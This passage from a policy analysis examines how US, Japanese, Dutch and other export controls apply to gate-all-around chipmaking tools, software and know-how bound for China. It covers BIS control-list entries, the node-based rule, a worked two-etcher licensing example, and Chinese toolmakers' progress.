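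BIS was stricter with GAA know-how than with technology for dry etchers or quantum technology. It fully exempted technology for the controlled dry etchers from the new deemed-export requirement. A newly hired Chinese engineer in California could therefore help design the etcher without a license under that requirement, but would need one to work on the GAA recipe that runs on it. For quantum technology, BIS issued a general license that also covers new hires from D:1 and D:5 countries, because it judged that losing them would be devastating to the field. It acknowledged that GAA companies also struggle to hire and keep foreign experts, but protected only their existing staff.

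### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, supported the general licenses but asked BIS to clarify several parts of the rule.

It pointed out that BIS had not defined "wafer production facility" and suggested setting a minimum number of wafers produced over a given period. A minimum would make compliance easier, but it could also exempt research lines that make only a few hundred wafers a month, where the GAA recipes that large fabs later use can be developed. Defining the facility by the work it does would avoid that problem.

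The association also found that BIS's explanation of its broader exemptions refers to employees who already have access to the technology, while the legal text requires only that they already have jobs. Suppose a Chinese engineer worked on chip packaging in September 2024 and moved to GAA development two years later. The text of the general license would let the engineer receive GAA recipes, but BIS also described that license as allowing employees to "continue access", which suggests that they must already have had it. The association asked whether both conditions apply.

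It also asked two narrower questions about reporting: whether an employer must file a termination report when an employee becomes a US permanent resident and no longer needs authorization, and whether one annual report can cover both exports and employees. The required contents of the reports suit joint projects better than staff, because BIS asks for the parties to a collaboration but not for details of each foreign employee. It does request those details for quantum technology.

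The Semiconductor Industry Association also proposed expanding the general license so that companies headquartered in the United States or in a group A:5 or A:6 country could share GAA technology among their own affiliates in A:5 and A:6 countries, regardless of when the work began. The risk seems modest because BIS already presumes approval for those destinations, the annual reports would continue, and the rules on Chinese employees would still apply at each affiliate. BIS would mainly lose the chance to review new projects before they start.

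BIS could settle these points in a final rule or published guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 chip rule, does not list 3E905 among the main changes.

### Design software for GAA chips

3E905 excludes design tools, but ECCN 3D006 still controls some of them, namely software "specially designed" for GAA chips. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on this control in December 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022).

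To fall under 3D006, the software must also be specially designed to turn a description of how signals move and change inside a chip into a finished layout, or to optimize the chip's power use or timing. Programs that only simulate a circuit or check a layout do neither, so they probably fall outside the entry.

The larger difficulty is that design programs are rarely specific to one type of transistor. Much of the information about the transistor comes from the foundry's process design kit, and the same program can lay out a FinFET chip with one kit and a GAA chip with another. BIS conceded in the Federal Register (2022) that design software "is not distinguished by the type or architecture of integrated circuit". It added that companies' proprietary information could make it hard to tell whether a program was specially designed for GAA. Software that meets the description needs a license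 for export to China, with or without a kit.

BIS asked the public which design software features were particularly suited to GAA, and suggested considering circuit placement, wiring, timing, power and heat, but FinFET designers need help with all of these too. A function that chooses the best width for each nanosheet would be a clearer marker of GAA software, since designers can widen a FinFET only by adding whole fins. But a supplier could sell that function as a separate module and leave the rest of its software outside 3D006.

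### The limits on sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 BIS briefly imposed a much broader control. It sent letters to the three leading suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, requiring licenses for software and technology in ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991. These entries cover less sensitive electronics items, including design tools for ordinary chips. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the requirement applied whenever a party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. It therefore affected Chinese chip designers whatever type of transistor they used.

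BIS said it sent the letters because of the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead describes them as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports that BIS withdrew the letters on July 2, as the two governments carried out a trade deal. This timing supports Trivium China's account. The requirement had applied to Cadence for 40 days, since its letter of May 23, according to the company filing cited in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*.

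*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) announced that Siemens had restored full access to 3D991 and 3E991 items and resumed sales, subject to the remaining export rules. Chinese customers thus regained the general-purpose tools, which can do much of the work on a GAA chip, but the withdrawal did not remove 3D006, the narrow GAA control, from the control list.

Design software sales to China still appeared to be allowed in late 2026. In October, ITHome's *新思科技拟寻求与中国 AI 实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* cited a Nikkei Asia report that Synopsys was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build AI design tools for the Chinese market. Synopsys had just agreed to develop a similar tool with OpenAI.

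The 2025 interruption also gave Chinese customers a reason to look for domestic software. Qiyunfang, a company linked to Huawei, announced in October 2025 that more than 20,000 engineers were using its tools, according to Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente*. That number does not show whether the tools can handle a GAA design. A Chinese supplier would need accurate data from a working GAA process to develop and test that ability, and such data is easier to get with a cooperative foundry nearby.

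The November 2026 rule restricts manufacturing instead. Foundries must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI processors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves designers in countries such as China fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese company may be able to design a GAA processor with American software but struggle to find a foreign foundry that can legally make it.

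## Controlling tools by process step compared with controlling fabs by node

Most steps in making a GAA transistor have an entry on the control list, but few of those entries are specific to GAA. In the table, "China group" means Macau and the D:5 countries, which include China.

| Step | Main entry | Do FinFETs need it too? | Where an export needs a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the silicon and silicon-germanium stack | 3B001.a.4 | No, but their source and drain use the same kind of tool | China group |
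| Cut the fins and shape the dummy gate | 3B001.c.1.c | Yes | Worldwide |
| Recess and release, dry etch | 3B001.c.1.a | No | Worldwide |
| Recess and release, wet etch | 3B001.c.2 | No | China group |
| Dry the wafer without collapsing small structures | 3B001.p.2 and p.4 | Yes | China group |
| Form inner spacers | 3B001.d.14; 3B993.d.1 and d.2 | No, but they use similar films beside the gate | China group for d.14; depends on the buyer for 3B993 |
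| Grow the source and drain | 3B001.a.4 | Yes | China group |
| Dope the sides of the structure with a plasma | 3B993.b.1 | Yes | Depends on the buyer |
| Deposit the gate insulator | None for hafnium oxide | Yes | Only under the node-based rule, for most tools |
| Deposit work-function metal | 3B001.d.8 | Yes | China group |
| Make contacts | Several in 3B001.d | Yes | China group |
| Measure three-dimensional structures with light | 3B994.q.3 | Yes | Depends on the buyer |
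| Use GAA process know-how | 3E905 | No | Worldwide |

The license column for tools follows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of December 2024. "Depends on the buyer" marks tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses in older fabs. BIS decided that these tools did not warrant a China-wide license requirement.

Only the silicon-germanium etchers both perform a step that FinFETs don't need and have a description that few other tools meet. Most of the other tool entries also affect FinFET fabs, but the United States already restricts sales of nearly everything to Chinese FinFET fabs under a rule that doesn't describe tools.

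### The rule for advanced fabs

The node-based control is section 744.23 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. An exporter needs a license for any item under US jurisdiction if it knows, or has reason to know, that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a China-group facility that produces advanced-node chips.

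"Any item" includes goods designated EAR99, which are under US jurisdiction but not on the eCFR's control list, so even ordinary solvent can need a license.

A logic chip counts as advanced-node if it is made "using a non-planar transistor architecture" or at a technology node "of 16/14 nanometers or less". GAA chips meet the first condition because their transistors are non-planar, so a fab could not escape the rule by calling its GAA process 20 nm. The GAA processes now in volume production also meet the second condition. BIS takes its node ranges from a 2016 industry roadmap, so a company's own name for its process does not determine its node under the rule.

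A node-based control has covered GAA production in China since October 2022, a year before BIS added the entries for silicon-germanium epitaxy and etching. The process-step entries matter mainly where the node-based rule does not apply or the exporter lacks the knowledge to apply it.

An exporter that knows a Chinese facility makes chips, but does not know which generation, needs a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology listed in the electronics category of the control list. This requirement does not cover EAR99 goods or items listed in other categories.

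BIS treats each building as a separate "facility", so a company can have an advanced fab and an ordinary one on the same site. If the buildings are connected so that production can span them, BIS applies the rule to both unless the exporter can show that the destination building does no advanced production.

BIS presumes denial of license applications for Chinese companies, and no license exception removes the advanced-node license requirement. BIS presumes approval for fabs in China, such as TSMC's FinFET plant in Nanjing, whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in a country in group A:5 or A:6.

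The same section restricts design software if the supplier knows that a customer will use it for an advanced-node chip to be made in China. This restriction covers software used for GAA chips, even if the software is too general to fall under 3D006. The clause does not cover a Chinese designer that plans to use a foreign foundry.

### Two etchers sent to three fabs

Suppose an American company makes two isotropic dry etchers. Their largest silicon-germanium-to-silicon selectivities, measured at 30 percent germanium, are 150:1 and 80:1. The company has orders from a Chinese 28 nm fab that makes only planar chips, a Chinese FinFET fab and a Japanese fab. None of the buyers is on the Entity List.

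The 150:1 etcher falls under 3B001.c.1.a. The 80:1 etcher is probably EAR99, unless it has some other listed feature. It falls below the 100:1 threshold, and the other dry-etch entries in 3B001 and 3B993 describe anisotropic tools or tools for different jobs. The etching item in 3B991, the general entry for less advanced chipmaking equipment, covers only "anisotropic dry methods".

| Buyer | 150:1 etcher | 80:1 etcher |
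|---|---|---|
| Chinese 28 nm fab | License required because of the tool; denial likely | No license required |
| Chinese FinFET fab | License required because of both the tool and the fab; presumption of denial | License required because of the fab; presumption of denial |
| Japanese fab | License requirement applies, but an exception is available | No license required |

The threshold makes a practical difference only for the 28 nm fab, because BIS would apply a presumption of denial to sales to the FinFET fab at any selectivity.

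The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the 150:1 etcher under two license requirements. Under the requirement for the China group, BIS would review an export to the 28 nm fab case by case, as it would for an epitaxy tool. Under the worldwide requirement, which BIS added in September 2024, exports to China face a presumption of denial. The exporter has to satisfy both requirements, so the stricter policy presumably determines the outcome.

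The order itself is also suspicious, since a planar 28 nm process has no nanosheets to release. BIS lists an order from a non-advanced fab for equipment designed for advanced-node production as a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before going ahead. BIS gives the listed tools as examples of such equipment, so a brochure that advertises the 80:1 etcher for nanosheet release could raise the same flag. The exporter might then have reason to know that the fab is not the non-advanced facility it appears to be.

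If the exporter did not know what the first Chinese fab made, the 150:1 etcher would still need a license. The 80:1 etcher apparently would not, because the clause on unknown nodes covers only listed items. Oddly, an anisotropic etcher in 3B991 would need a license, even though the isotropic 80:1 etcher is more useful for GAA.

The exporter can use the Implemented Export Controls exception for Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) gives Japan's eligibility date for this etcher as September 6, 2024, the day BIS published the worldwide requirement. South Korea and Taiwan, where Samsung and TSMC are based, were not on the list as of December 2, 2024. Exporting the 150:1 etcher to either place required a license or a different exception, but exporting the 80:1 etcher required neither.

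These results are based on the December 2024 rule and the text of section 744.23 that BIS posted in February 2025. They appear to still hold, since ChinaTalk found no substantive update to the equipment controls between then and mid-2026.

A real Chinese FinFET fab may well be on the Entity List. If its listing carries a "footnote 5" designation, BIS does not apply the advanced-node requirement in section 744.23, because the listing already requires a license for the same items. The 80:1 etcher would therefore still need a license under the listing.

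### What an exporter has to know

An exporter applying a process-step control mainly needs to know its own product. A buyer cannot change an etcher's selectivity by lying about its plans. The control does depend on the toolmaker to measure and report performance honestly, but BIS can usually question a toolmaker more easily than a fab in China.

A process-step control can also apply before a fab reaches an advanced node. Section 744.23 covers items for development only if they are going to a facility where advanced-node production already occurs. Under US export rules, "development" includes prototypes and pilot production, so a separate building that makes only trial GAA wafers may fall outside the advanced-node clause, even though a company would first need a release etcher there. Sending the 150:1 etcher to that building still requires a license.

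The node-based rule also depends on where the fab is. If a Chinese company built a GAA fab in Malaysia, the facility would be outside the China group. The worldwide requirement on dry etchers would still apply, but most of the other tool entries would not.

On the other hand, the node-based rule covers equipment that BIS has not listed. Many steps in a GAA process use ordinary furnaces, pumps, cleaning tools and chemicals, and listing all of these would interfere with fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. The node-based rule cuts off only fabs known to be advanced. It also covers hafnium oxide tools and the 80:1 etcher without requiring BIS to predict which tools will matter.

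That breadth is useful only if exporters can identify the fab. Commenters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to name the facilities that make advanced-node chips, and in December 2024 BIS responded in part by adding companies to the Entity List. But companies can change their names, and two of that rule's red flags concern new customers that share senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or that order something originally designed for one. Another concerns orders from distributors for tools that the supplier would normally customize for the fab or install itself.

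A fab can also change what it produces. BIS created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility for certain listed fabs that do not currently make advanced-node chips. Its conditions give an idea of how much monitoring such changes require. The exporter must notify BIS 45 days before a shipment, report the installation of equipment within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced-node chips. If the exporter learns that the fab has started making them, it must report this within one business day. BIS expected 306 advance notices, 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year, although only one entity was eligible at the start.

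The exception does not cover anything in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 or 3B994. Even when BIS is willing to let a fab buy equipment, it uses the list of tools to limit what the fab can have.

Node definitions also have thresholds that manufacturers can work around. BIS used to define advanced DRAM by a half-pitch (a measure of how closely lines repeat) of 18 nm or less. Fabs could fit much more memory on a chip while keeping the half-pitch above 18 nm, by using more compact cells or stacking them. In December 2024 BIS replaced the half-pitch with limits on cell area and memory density. The logic definition is harder to evade this way because "non-planar" describes a structure. An outside laboratory can confirm the structure by cutting open a finished chip, but by then the fab already has its tools.

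### Entries that affected older fabs

A process-step control can restrict the wrong buyers if its description is too broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its first China-specific tool entries in a single code, 3B090, in October 2022. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved them into 3B001 and 3B002 and revised some of them in response to comments. The clearest mistakes were the tungsten and cobalt entries, which covered tools for 90 nm and 65 nm chips until BIS narrowed the tungsten entry and dropped the cobalt entry.

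The 28 nm and 65 nm nodes are both several generations older than the 16/14 nm boundary in section 744.23. Because fabs at these two nodes use many of the same tools, an overbroad entry of this kind can affect a large part of China's ordinary chip production and the American companies that supply it.

The December 2024 rule made a more general correction by moving seven groups of tools from 3B001 to 3B993 because older fabs also use them. These were the silicon-carbon film tools and tools for high-aspect-ratio etching, annealing, cleaning and less advanced lithography. BIS now reserves 3B001 for tools that it considers exclusive to advanced-node production or designed specifically for it. For 3B993, BIS selects tools by process step, then uses the buyer to decide which sales need a license.

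BIS also deleted entry 3B001.d.11 in December 2024 because its parameters did not describe the equipment BIS had meant to control. Three other deposition entries already covered that equipment. Errors like these are hard to avoid when a regulator has to describe a machine by a few measurable properties and understands it less well than its makers do. BIS acknowledged in the same rule that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

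### Tools just under the threshold

The 80:1 etcher is only slightly worse than one that meets the threshold. With a 100 percent over-etch, it would remove about 0.75 nm of silicon from the edges of a 30 nm wide sheet, compared with 0.6 nm at 100:1.

Entry 3B993 covers imprint lithography tools and anisotropic etchers that narrowly miss the criteria of the main controls, but it does not do the same for isotropic etchers. Lowering an isotropic etcher's selectivity from 100:1 to 99:1 can therefore replace a worldwide license requirement with one that applies only to particular buyers and uses.

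Adding an entry to 3B993 for isotropic etchers, with a selectivity threshold of, say, 50:1, would close most of that gap. Tools that narrowly miss the existing control would then fall under the clause on unknown nodes, but not every sale to China would require a license. BIS would first have to find out whether older fabs use such etchers for other purposes, or it could repeat the mistakes it made with tungsten and cobalt.

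Another remedy is to remove conditions that have little to do with performance, as BIS did with the vacuum condition for epitaxy tools. This works when the remaining conditions describe what the tool can do, but it does not help with a selectivity threshold, which already measures performance and still has to be set at some value.

### Upgrades after delivery

A buyer can also improve an 80:1 etcher after delivery. New gas lines, a different plasma source or better temperature control might raise its selectivity above 100:1. 3B001 covers specially designed components and accessories as well as complete tools, so an upgrade kit made for this purpose could need a license. The entry probably would not cover a general-purpose valve or gas controller, or parts from a supplier outside US jurisdiction.

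How the controls apply to software is less clear. A toolmaker could build an etcher with a high-selectivity mode and ship it with that mode locked. In December 2024 BIS clarified that a key for software has the same classification as the software, while a key for hardware is classified with the hardware or under the corresponding software entry. This clarification doesn't cover keys that unlock dormant functions in a tool that already works. For those, BIS referred to existing policies, which vary by product category. The etcher would need a license from the start if "largest" selectivity includes the locked mode. Otherwise, the control would depend on how BIS treats the key.

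BIS has more influence when the modified tool needs service. A request to maintain equipment is another red flag if a third party has altered the equipment for a more advanced use that would normally require a license. The toolmaker must resolve the red flag before sending engineers or parts. The wording does not clearly cover changes made by the fab's own staff, but those changes could still give the toolmaker reason to know that the fab has moved to advanced chips.

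### Tools already in China

A new entry does not remove tools that Chinese fabs already own. The December 2024 rule also let some shipments that were in transit on January 6, 2025 arrive under the old terms through February 3.

US jurisdiction continues after delivery. Under the regulations, a change of user or use within a country can count as a "transfer" that requires a license. If the 28 nm fab sold its 80:1 etcher to the FinFET fab, or began making FinFETs with it, either change could require a license from BIS. Moving the etcher from a warehouse to the fab that originally ordered it would not require one. In practice, BIS would rely on a Chinese company to apply for a license it would probably not get, or on someone else to report the transfer.

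Parts, service and software give BIS more practical influence. Plasma wears away some of an etcher's parts, so they need regular replacement, and section 744.23 covers those parts at a known advanced-node facility whether or not they are on the control list. Similarly, if BIS imposes an export license requirement after the original sale, the supplier needs authorization to issue the next key for a renewable software license, even though the customer already has the tool and has used the software. Denying authorization could stop a machine that depends on periodic renewals, but not one with a permanent software license and a stock of spare parts.

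These controls depend on knowing where a tool is and what it does. Process-step controls work best before a tool is delivered, while the limits on parts and service at advanced fabs come mainly from the node-based rule and the Entity List. If BIS relied only on process-step controls, it would have much less influence over the many tools that China bought before those controls existed.

### Steps shared with FinFETs and memory

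Different kinds of chips share many process steps, so a tool that BIS licenses for one kind can later help make another. BIS can attach conditions to a license, but the tool can still physically do the other work. For example, an ALD tool for memory contacts may also suit logic contacts. Even the silicon-germanium etch may not stay specific to GAA, since some proposed three-dimensional DRAM designs also start from stacks of silicon and silicon-germanium and remove one of the two.

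BIS could refuse licenses for all shared tools, but that would turn a control on GAA into a control on much of the chip industry. If it grants licenses for memory or older logic, it has to monitor what the buyer makes, and the process-step control loses its main advantage.

Shared tools also make it easier for an established FinFET fab to move to GAA. Such a fab already has tools for fins, dummy gates, source and drain growth, gate metal and contacts, although some may not meet the tighter tolerances. It mainly lacks equipment for the release, sufficiently precise tools for the recess and inner spacers, and the know-how to combine the steps. A control on the silicon-germanium etch could therefore hold back the fab even if it owned nearly everything else, but only if it could not make do with an 80:1 etcher, or with a wet bench and a selective liquid.

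## Whether China can get the same tools from allied or domestic suppliers

American export controls on release etchers slow a Chinese fab only if it can't buy comparable etchers from another supplier. Companies outside the United States, mostly in Japan and the Netherlands, make tools for every GAA step, and China's own tool industry is growing.

### Who makes the tools

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers or likely entrants |
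|---|---|---|
| Silicon and silicon-germanium epitaxy | Applied Materials (US), ASM International (Netherlands) | NAURA, AMEC, SiCarrier |
| Dry etching of silicon-germanium | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, NAURA, Beijing E-Town |
| Wet etching and drying | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam Research (US), SEMES (South Korea) | ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary, NAURA |
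| ALD of gate insulator and metal | ASM International (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron and Kokusai (Japan), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Jusung and Wonik IPS (South Korea) | AMEC, Piotech, NAURA, Leadmicro |

ASM International helped found ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, but the two are separate companies. ASM International is the largest supplier of ALD tools that process one wafer at a time, and says it has more than half of that market. Market surveys usually group silicon-germanium etchers with all other dry etchers, so they don't show which supplier leads in that step.

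The United States is strongest in epitaxy and dry selective etching. A Chinese buyer that lost access to both Applied Materials and Lam would have one main alternative for each step, ASM International for epitaxy and Tokyo Electron for dry selective etching. The leading suppliers of wet etching and atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools are Japanese and Dutch, so American controls alone on those tools would achieve little.

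### What Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control

Japan's trade ministry added 23 kinds of chipmaking tool to its control list in July 2023. The Dutch government added a shorter set that September, focused on tools that Dutch companies sell. The US added its main entries for the GAA steps in October.

For epitaxy, the American, Japanese and Dutch controls had the same upper limit of 685 °C and the same strict condition on vacuum or inert gas between process steps. The United States later dropped the vacuum condition. Unless Japan and the Netherlands have done the same, a reactor with a slightly poorer vacuum would be on the American list but not on theirs.

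Japan's list also has the 100:1 selectivity threshold for silicon-germanium etching, for both dry and wet tools. The Dutch list of 2023 had no such entry, which made little difference because no large Dutch company makes these etchers. The Dutch list did cover atomic layer deposition (ALD) of titanium-aluminum carbide, the gate metal in the US entry d.8. In November 2025, an update to the European Union's common list added epitaxy, etching and ALD equipment, so the other member states now control these types of tool too.

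South Korea mostly follows the lists of the multilateral export-control groups, which had no entry for silicon-germanium etching when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its September 2024 rule. Korean companies are minor suppliers of release etchers but significant suppliers of tools for atomic layer deposition (ALD) and wet processing.

Japanese and Dutch control lists match the US list more closely than their licensing policies match US policy. Japan and the Netherlands require a license to send these tools to China, but neither announced a general presumption of denial. They also have no close equivalent of section 744.23, the US rule that covers almost any item going to a known advanced fab. Tokyo Electron could probably sell an 80:1 etcher to a Chinese FinFET fab without a license from any government, while an American company would need one and be refused.

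### License Exception Implemented Export Controls

BIS keeps a table of the items and countries eligible for License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). A country qualifies for an item once its own export control list uses equivalent technical parameters, and exporters can then ship that item there without an individual license.

The exception matters only for items that would otherwise need a license worldwide. The GAA items in that group are the dry etchers, their software and technology, and the process know-how in 3E905.

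Taiwan did not qualify for the exception in December 2024 because it was in neither the table nor country group A:1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would therefore review Lam's export of a release etcher to TSMC case by case, unless another exception applied. BIS would hardly want to refuse, but American suppliers have to do paperwork for sales to TSMC that they do not have to do for sales to customers in Japan.

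License Exception IEC is limited as a way of closing off China's alternatives. BIS tests whether a country's technical parameters match its own, but a match doesn't determine how that country decides on applications for China or whether it restricts servicing. A government could qualify for the exception and still approve sales that BIS would deny. The exception doesn't permit anyone to send the tool on to China.

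### The foreign direct product rules

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed direct authority over many foreign-made tools by creating two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. Each rule applies only if a shipment meets both a product test and a destination test.

Almost any tool meets the product test, because containing one chip made with American technology is enough. Every modern etcher or ALD tool has many controllers that run on chips, and nearly all chips come from fabs that use some American equipment.

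The destination test differs between the rules:

- One rule applies to shipments to Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, whoever the buyer is. It covers the more sensitive entries in 3B001, among them a.4 for epitaxy, all of c for etching and all of d for deposition.
- The other applies when a company with a "footnote 5" designation on the Entity List is involved. It covers a longer list of tools, including most of those in 3B991 and 3B993.

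BIS then exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption avoids a direct clash with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies matter most, and lets those two governments decide whether to restrict their companies' tools.

Suppose a Chinese FinFET fab with a footnote 5 designation wants the two isotropic etchers from the earlier example, with selectivities of 150:1 and 80:1. Whether it can get each one depends on where the tool ships from.

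| Shipped from | 150:1 etcher | 80:1 etcher |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US license required; denial likely | US license required; denial likely |
| Japan | Japanese license required; exempt from the US rule | Probably no license required |
| South Korea | US license required | Probably no license required |
| China | No effective license requirement | No effective license requirement |

The right-hand column is more troubling for BIS. The foreign direct product rules cover only listed tools, so they do not cover a foreign-made 80:1 etcher. The Entity List fills this gap for American-made etchers.

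The exemption appears to depend on the country a tool is shipped from, not on the maker's nationality. ASM International is Dutch, but it builds most of its tools in Singapore and South Korea. If so, an ASM epitaxy tool sent to China from Singapore would need an American license, while the same tool sent from the Netherlands would need only a Dutch one. American toolmakers also build equipment in Southeast Asia. Their listed tools stay under US control there, but an unlisted one, such as the 80:1 etcher, might not. Separate limits on what US persons can do for advanced Chinese fabs could still prevent the sale.

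### Servicing by allied companies

After a toolmaker sells a machine, its engineers install and calibrate it, replace worn parts and help the fab adjust recipes. ChinaTalk reports that American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work at advanced Chinese fabs, whereas Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service installed tools, even tools they would no longer let them sell. Servicing in China can bring in up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income, so the companies have a strong reason to continue.

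Some experts think that if allied suppliers stopped servicing their tools in China, the tools would be unusable within a year. ChinaTalk is skeptical, because Tokyo Electron and ASML hire most of their service engineers in China, often through local subcontractors. If the companies left, the engineers would stay, and the fabs could hire them.

That argument is convincing for routine maintenance but less so for a new GAA line, where the fab needs help getting a process to work for the first time. An engineer in Shanghai who has serviced FinFET etchers for ten years may never have seen a production recess etch, and the colleagues who have are in Japan, Taiwan or the United States. Parts are also a problem, because local engineers still need replacements for worn components such as chucks.

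### How far Chinese tools have got

Chinese toolmakers often announce new products, but an announcement shows only that a machine exists. The next stage is customer evaluation, in which a fab runs the tool on test wafers for months and may send it back. Volume use means the fab has ordered more of the same tool and runs product wafers through it every day. Volume use at 28 nm is still weak evidence that a tool would work in a nanosheet process.

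ChinaTalk judged in mid-2026 that Chinese etching and deposition tools were already at or near the level needed for advanced chip production. It expected the tools to have lower throughput, and Chinese toolmakers to have trouble building enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly. That judgment covers etching and deposition broadly, but Chinese capability looks uneven across the individual GAA steps.

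In epitaxy, NAURA has sold silicon reactors in volume, largely for power devices and older chips. AMEC, a Shanghai company best known for plasma etchers, launched a reduced-pressure epitaxy tool in September 2025. Huawei-backed SiCarrier showed epitaxy equipment among its many new tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025. Growing source and drain material at low temperature, or stacks of silicon and silicon-germanium with sharp boundaries, is harder than growing plain silicon, and evidence that Chinese tools do either in volume is lacking. The trench-filling experiment at the Institute of Microelectronics shows that Chinese researchers understand the chemistry, but not that a domestic reactor can repeat the result on thousands of 300 mm wafers.

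Dry selective etching is probably the weakest of the three. AMEC and NAURA have experience in plasma etching, but most of the tools they are known for etch downward. Beijing E-Town has owned Mattson Technology, a California maker of dry strip and etch tools, since 2016. This gives it relevant experience, but US rules still cover tools and technology from Mattson's American operations. Chinese toolmakers rarely publish selectivities. Fudan University's selectivity of 87:1 is close to the US threshold, but a university result is weak evidence that every chamber in a fleet can match it.

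China has a much better supply of wet-processing tools. The Shanghai subsidiary of California-based ACM Research makes single-wafer cleaning tools that major Chinese fabs use in volume. A fab could in principle use such a tool to etch silicon-germanium if it had a suitable liquid and could dry the sheets without damaging them.

Chinese ALD tools are more advanced for insulating films than for gate metals. Leadmicro has supplied tools for hafnium-based gate insulators to a 28 nm production line, and Piotech sells tools for silicon-based insulating films. In September 2025 AMEC launched a series of ALD tools for metal gates, including one for titanium-aluminum films, the same family as the carbide in d.8. Because that tool targets a controlled step, its launch suggests that AMEC expects Chinese customers will not be able to buy the foreign version. How well the films coat the underside of a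 nanosheet is unknown.

### How many machines a GAA line needs

Low throughput would be a serious handicap for a fab that wanted to replace all its tools. It matters less for a single new step in a small line. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month has to process about 14 an hour at each step. The number of chambers it needs is

N = R / (r × u)

where R is the number of wafers per hour for the whole line, r is the number that one chamber can process per hour and u is the fraction of time the chamber is available.

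| Step | Assumed time per wafer | Chambers needed at 75 percent availability | If each wafer takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release etch | 6 minutes | 2 | 4 |
| Stack growth | 40 minutes | 13 | 25 |

The 40 minutes is within the range that imec reported for its more complex stacks, but the 6 minutes for the release is only a plausible figure. With these assumptions, the fab needs two extra chambers to make up for a slow domestic etcher, which is only a nuisance, but a dozen to make up for slow epitaxy. Throughput is therefore a poor reason to expect the export control on etch tools to remain effective. Uniformity and reliability are better reasons, because extra machines can't fix a sheet that has lost half its thickness.

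### Imported parts and precursors

A Chinese tool can be Chinese in design and still depend on foreign parts. The ones that matter most for GAA steps come from a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and Japan:

- Fast valves for ALD, from Swagelok in the United States and Fujikin in Japan.
- Radio-frequency power supplies for plasmas, from Advanced Energy and MKS in the United States, with other makers in Europe and Japan.
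- Electrostatic chucks, from Japanese companies such as NGK and Shinko.
- Precursors for ALD, from specialty chemical companies in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea.

A domestic valve for a deposition tool can work perfectly in a demonstration and still wear out too soon in production. Depositing a 2 nm film at 0.1 nm per cycle takes 20 cycles. At 10 wafers an hour, a valve that opens once per cycle opens about 1.75 million times in a year of continuous work, and it has to close fully each time to keep the two gases apart.

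US rules already restrict many of these parts. Section 744.23 requires a license for items on the control list if the exporter knows they will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put NAURA, Piotech, SiCarrier and ACM's Shanghai subsidiary on the Entity List, which extends the license requirement to parts that are not on the control list. BIS wrote that such listings were meant to impair the companies' ability to make chipmaking equipment. It did not add AMEC, so a US exporter could still ship AMEC an ordinary valve that is not on the control list.

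Japanese and European parts are harder to stop. ChinaTalk also describes a large trade in copied parts from unauthorized vendors, who sometimes work from leaked designs. Copying probably works better for a chuck or a nozzle than for a precursor, because the fab has to trust that every delivery of a precursor is pure.

### The order on Hua Hong

In April 2026 the Commerce Department tried a narrower measure, sending letters that told at least a handful of companies to halt certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). Lam, Applied Materials and the American inspection-tool maker KLA were believed to be among the recipients.

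US officials thought the two facilities might make China's most advanced chips. One was Fab 6 in Shanghai, which Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali lists on its website as a 28/22 nm fab. The other, Fab 8a, was not on the website and was believed to be under construction. Huali had started developing a 7 nm process at Fab 6 in 2025, with support from SiCarrier, and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month at first.

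The chips are FinFETs, but the case is relevant to GAA because it shows how BIS can respond when a fab changes what it makes. An exporter who relied on the website would have thought Fab 6 was a 28 nm plant and could have shipped unlisted tools to it. A letter from the department removes that uncertainty for the companies that receive it, but only after officials have learned of the project, which here happened the year after development began.

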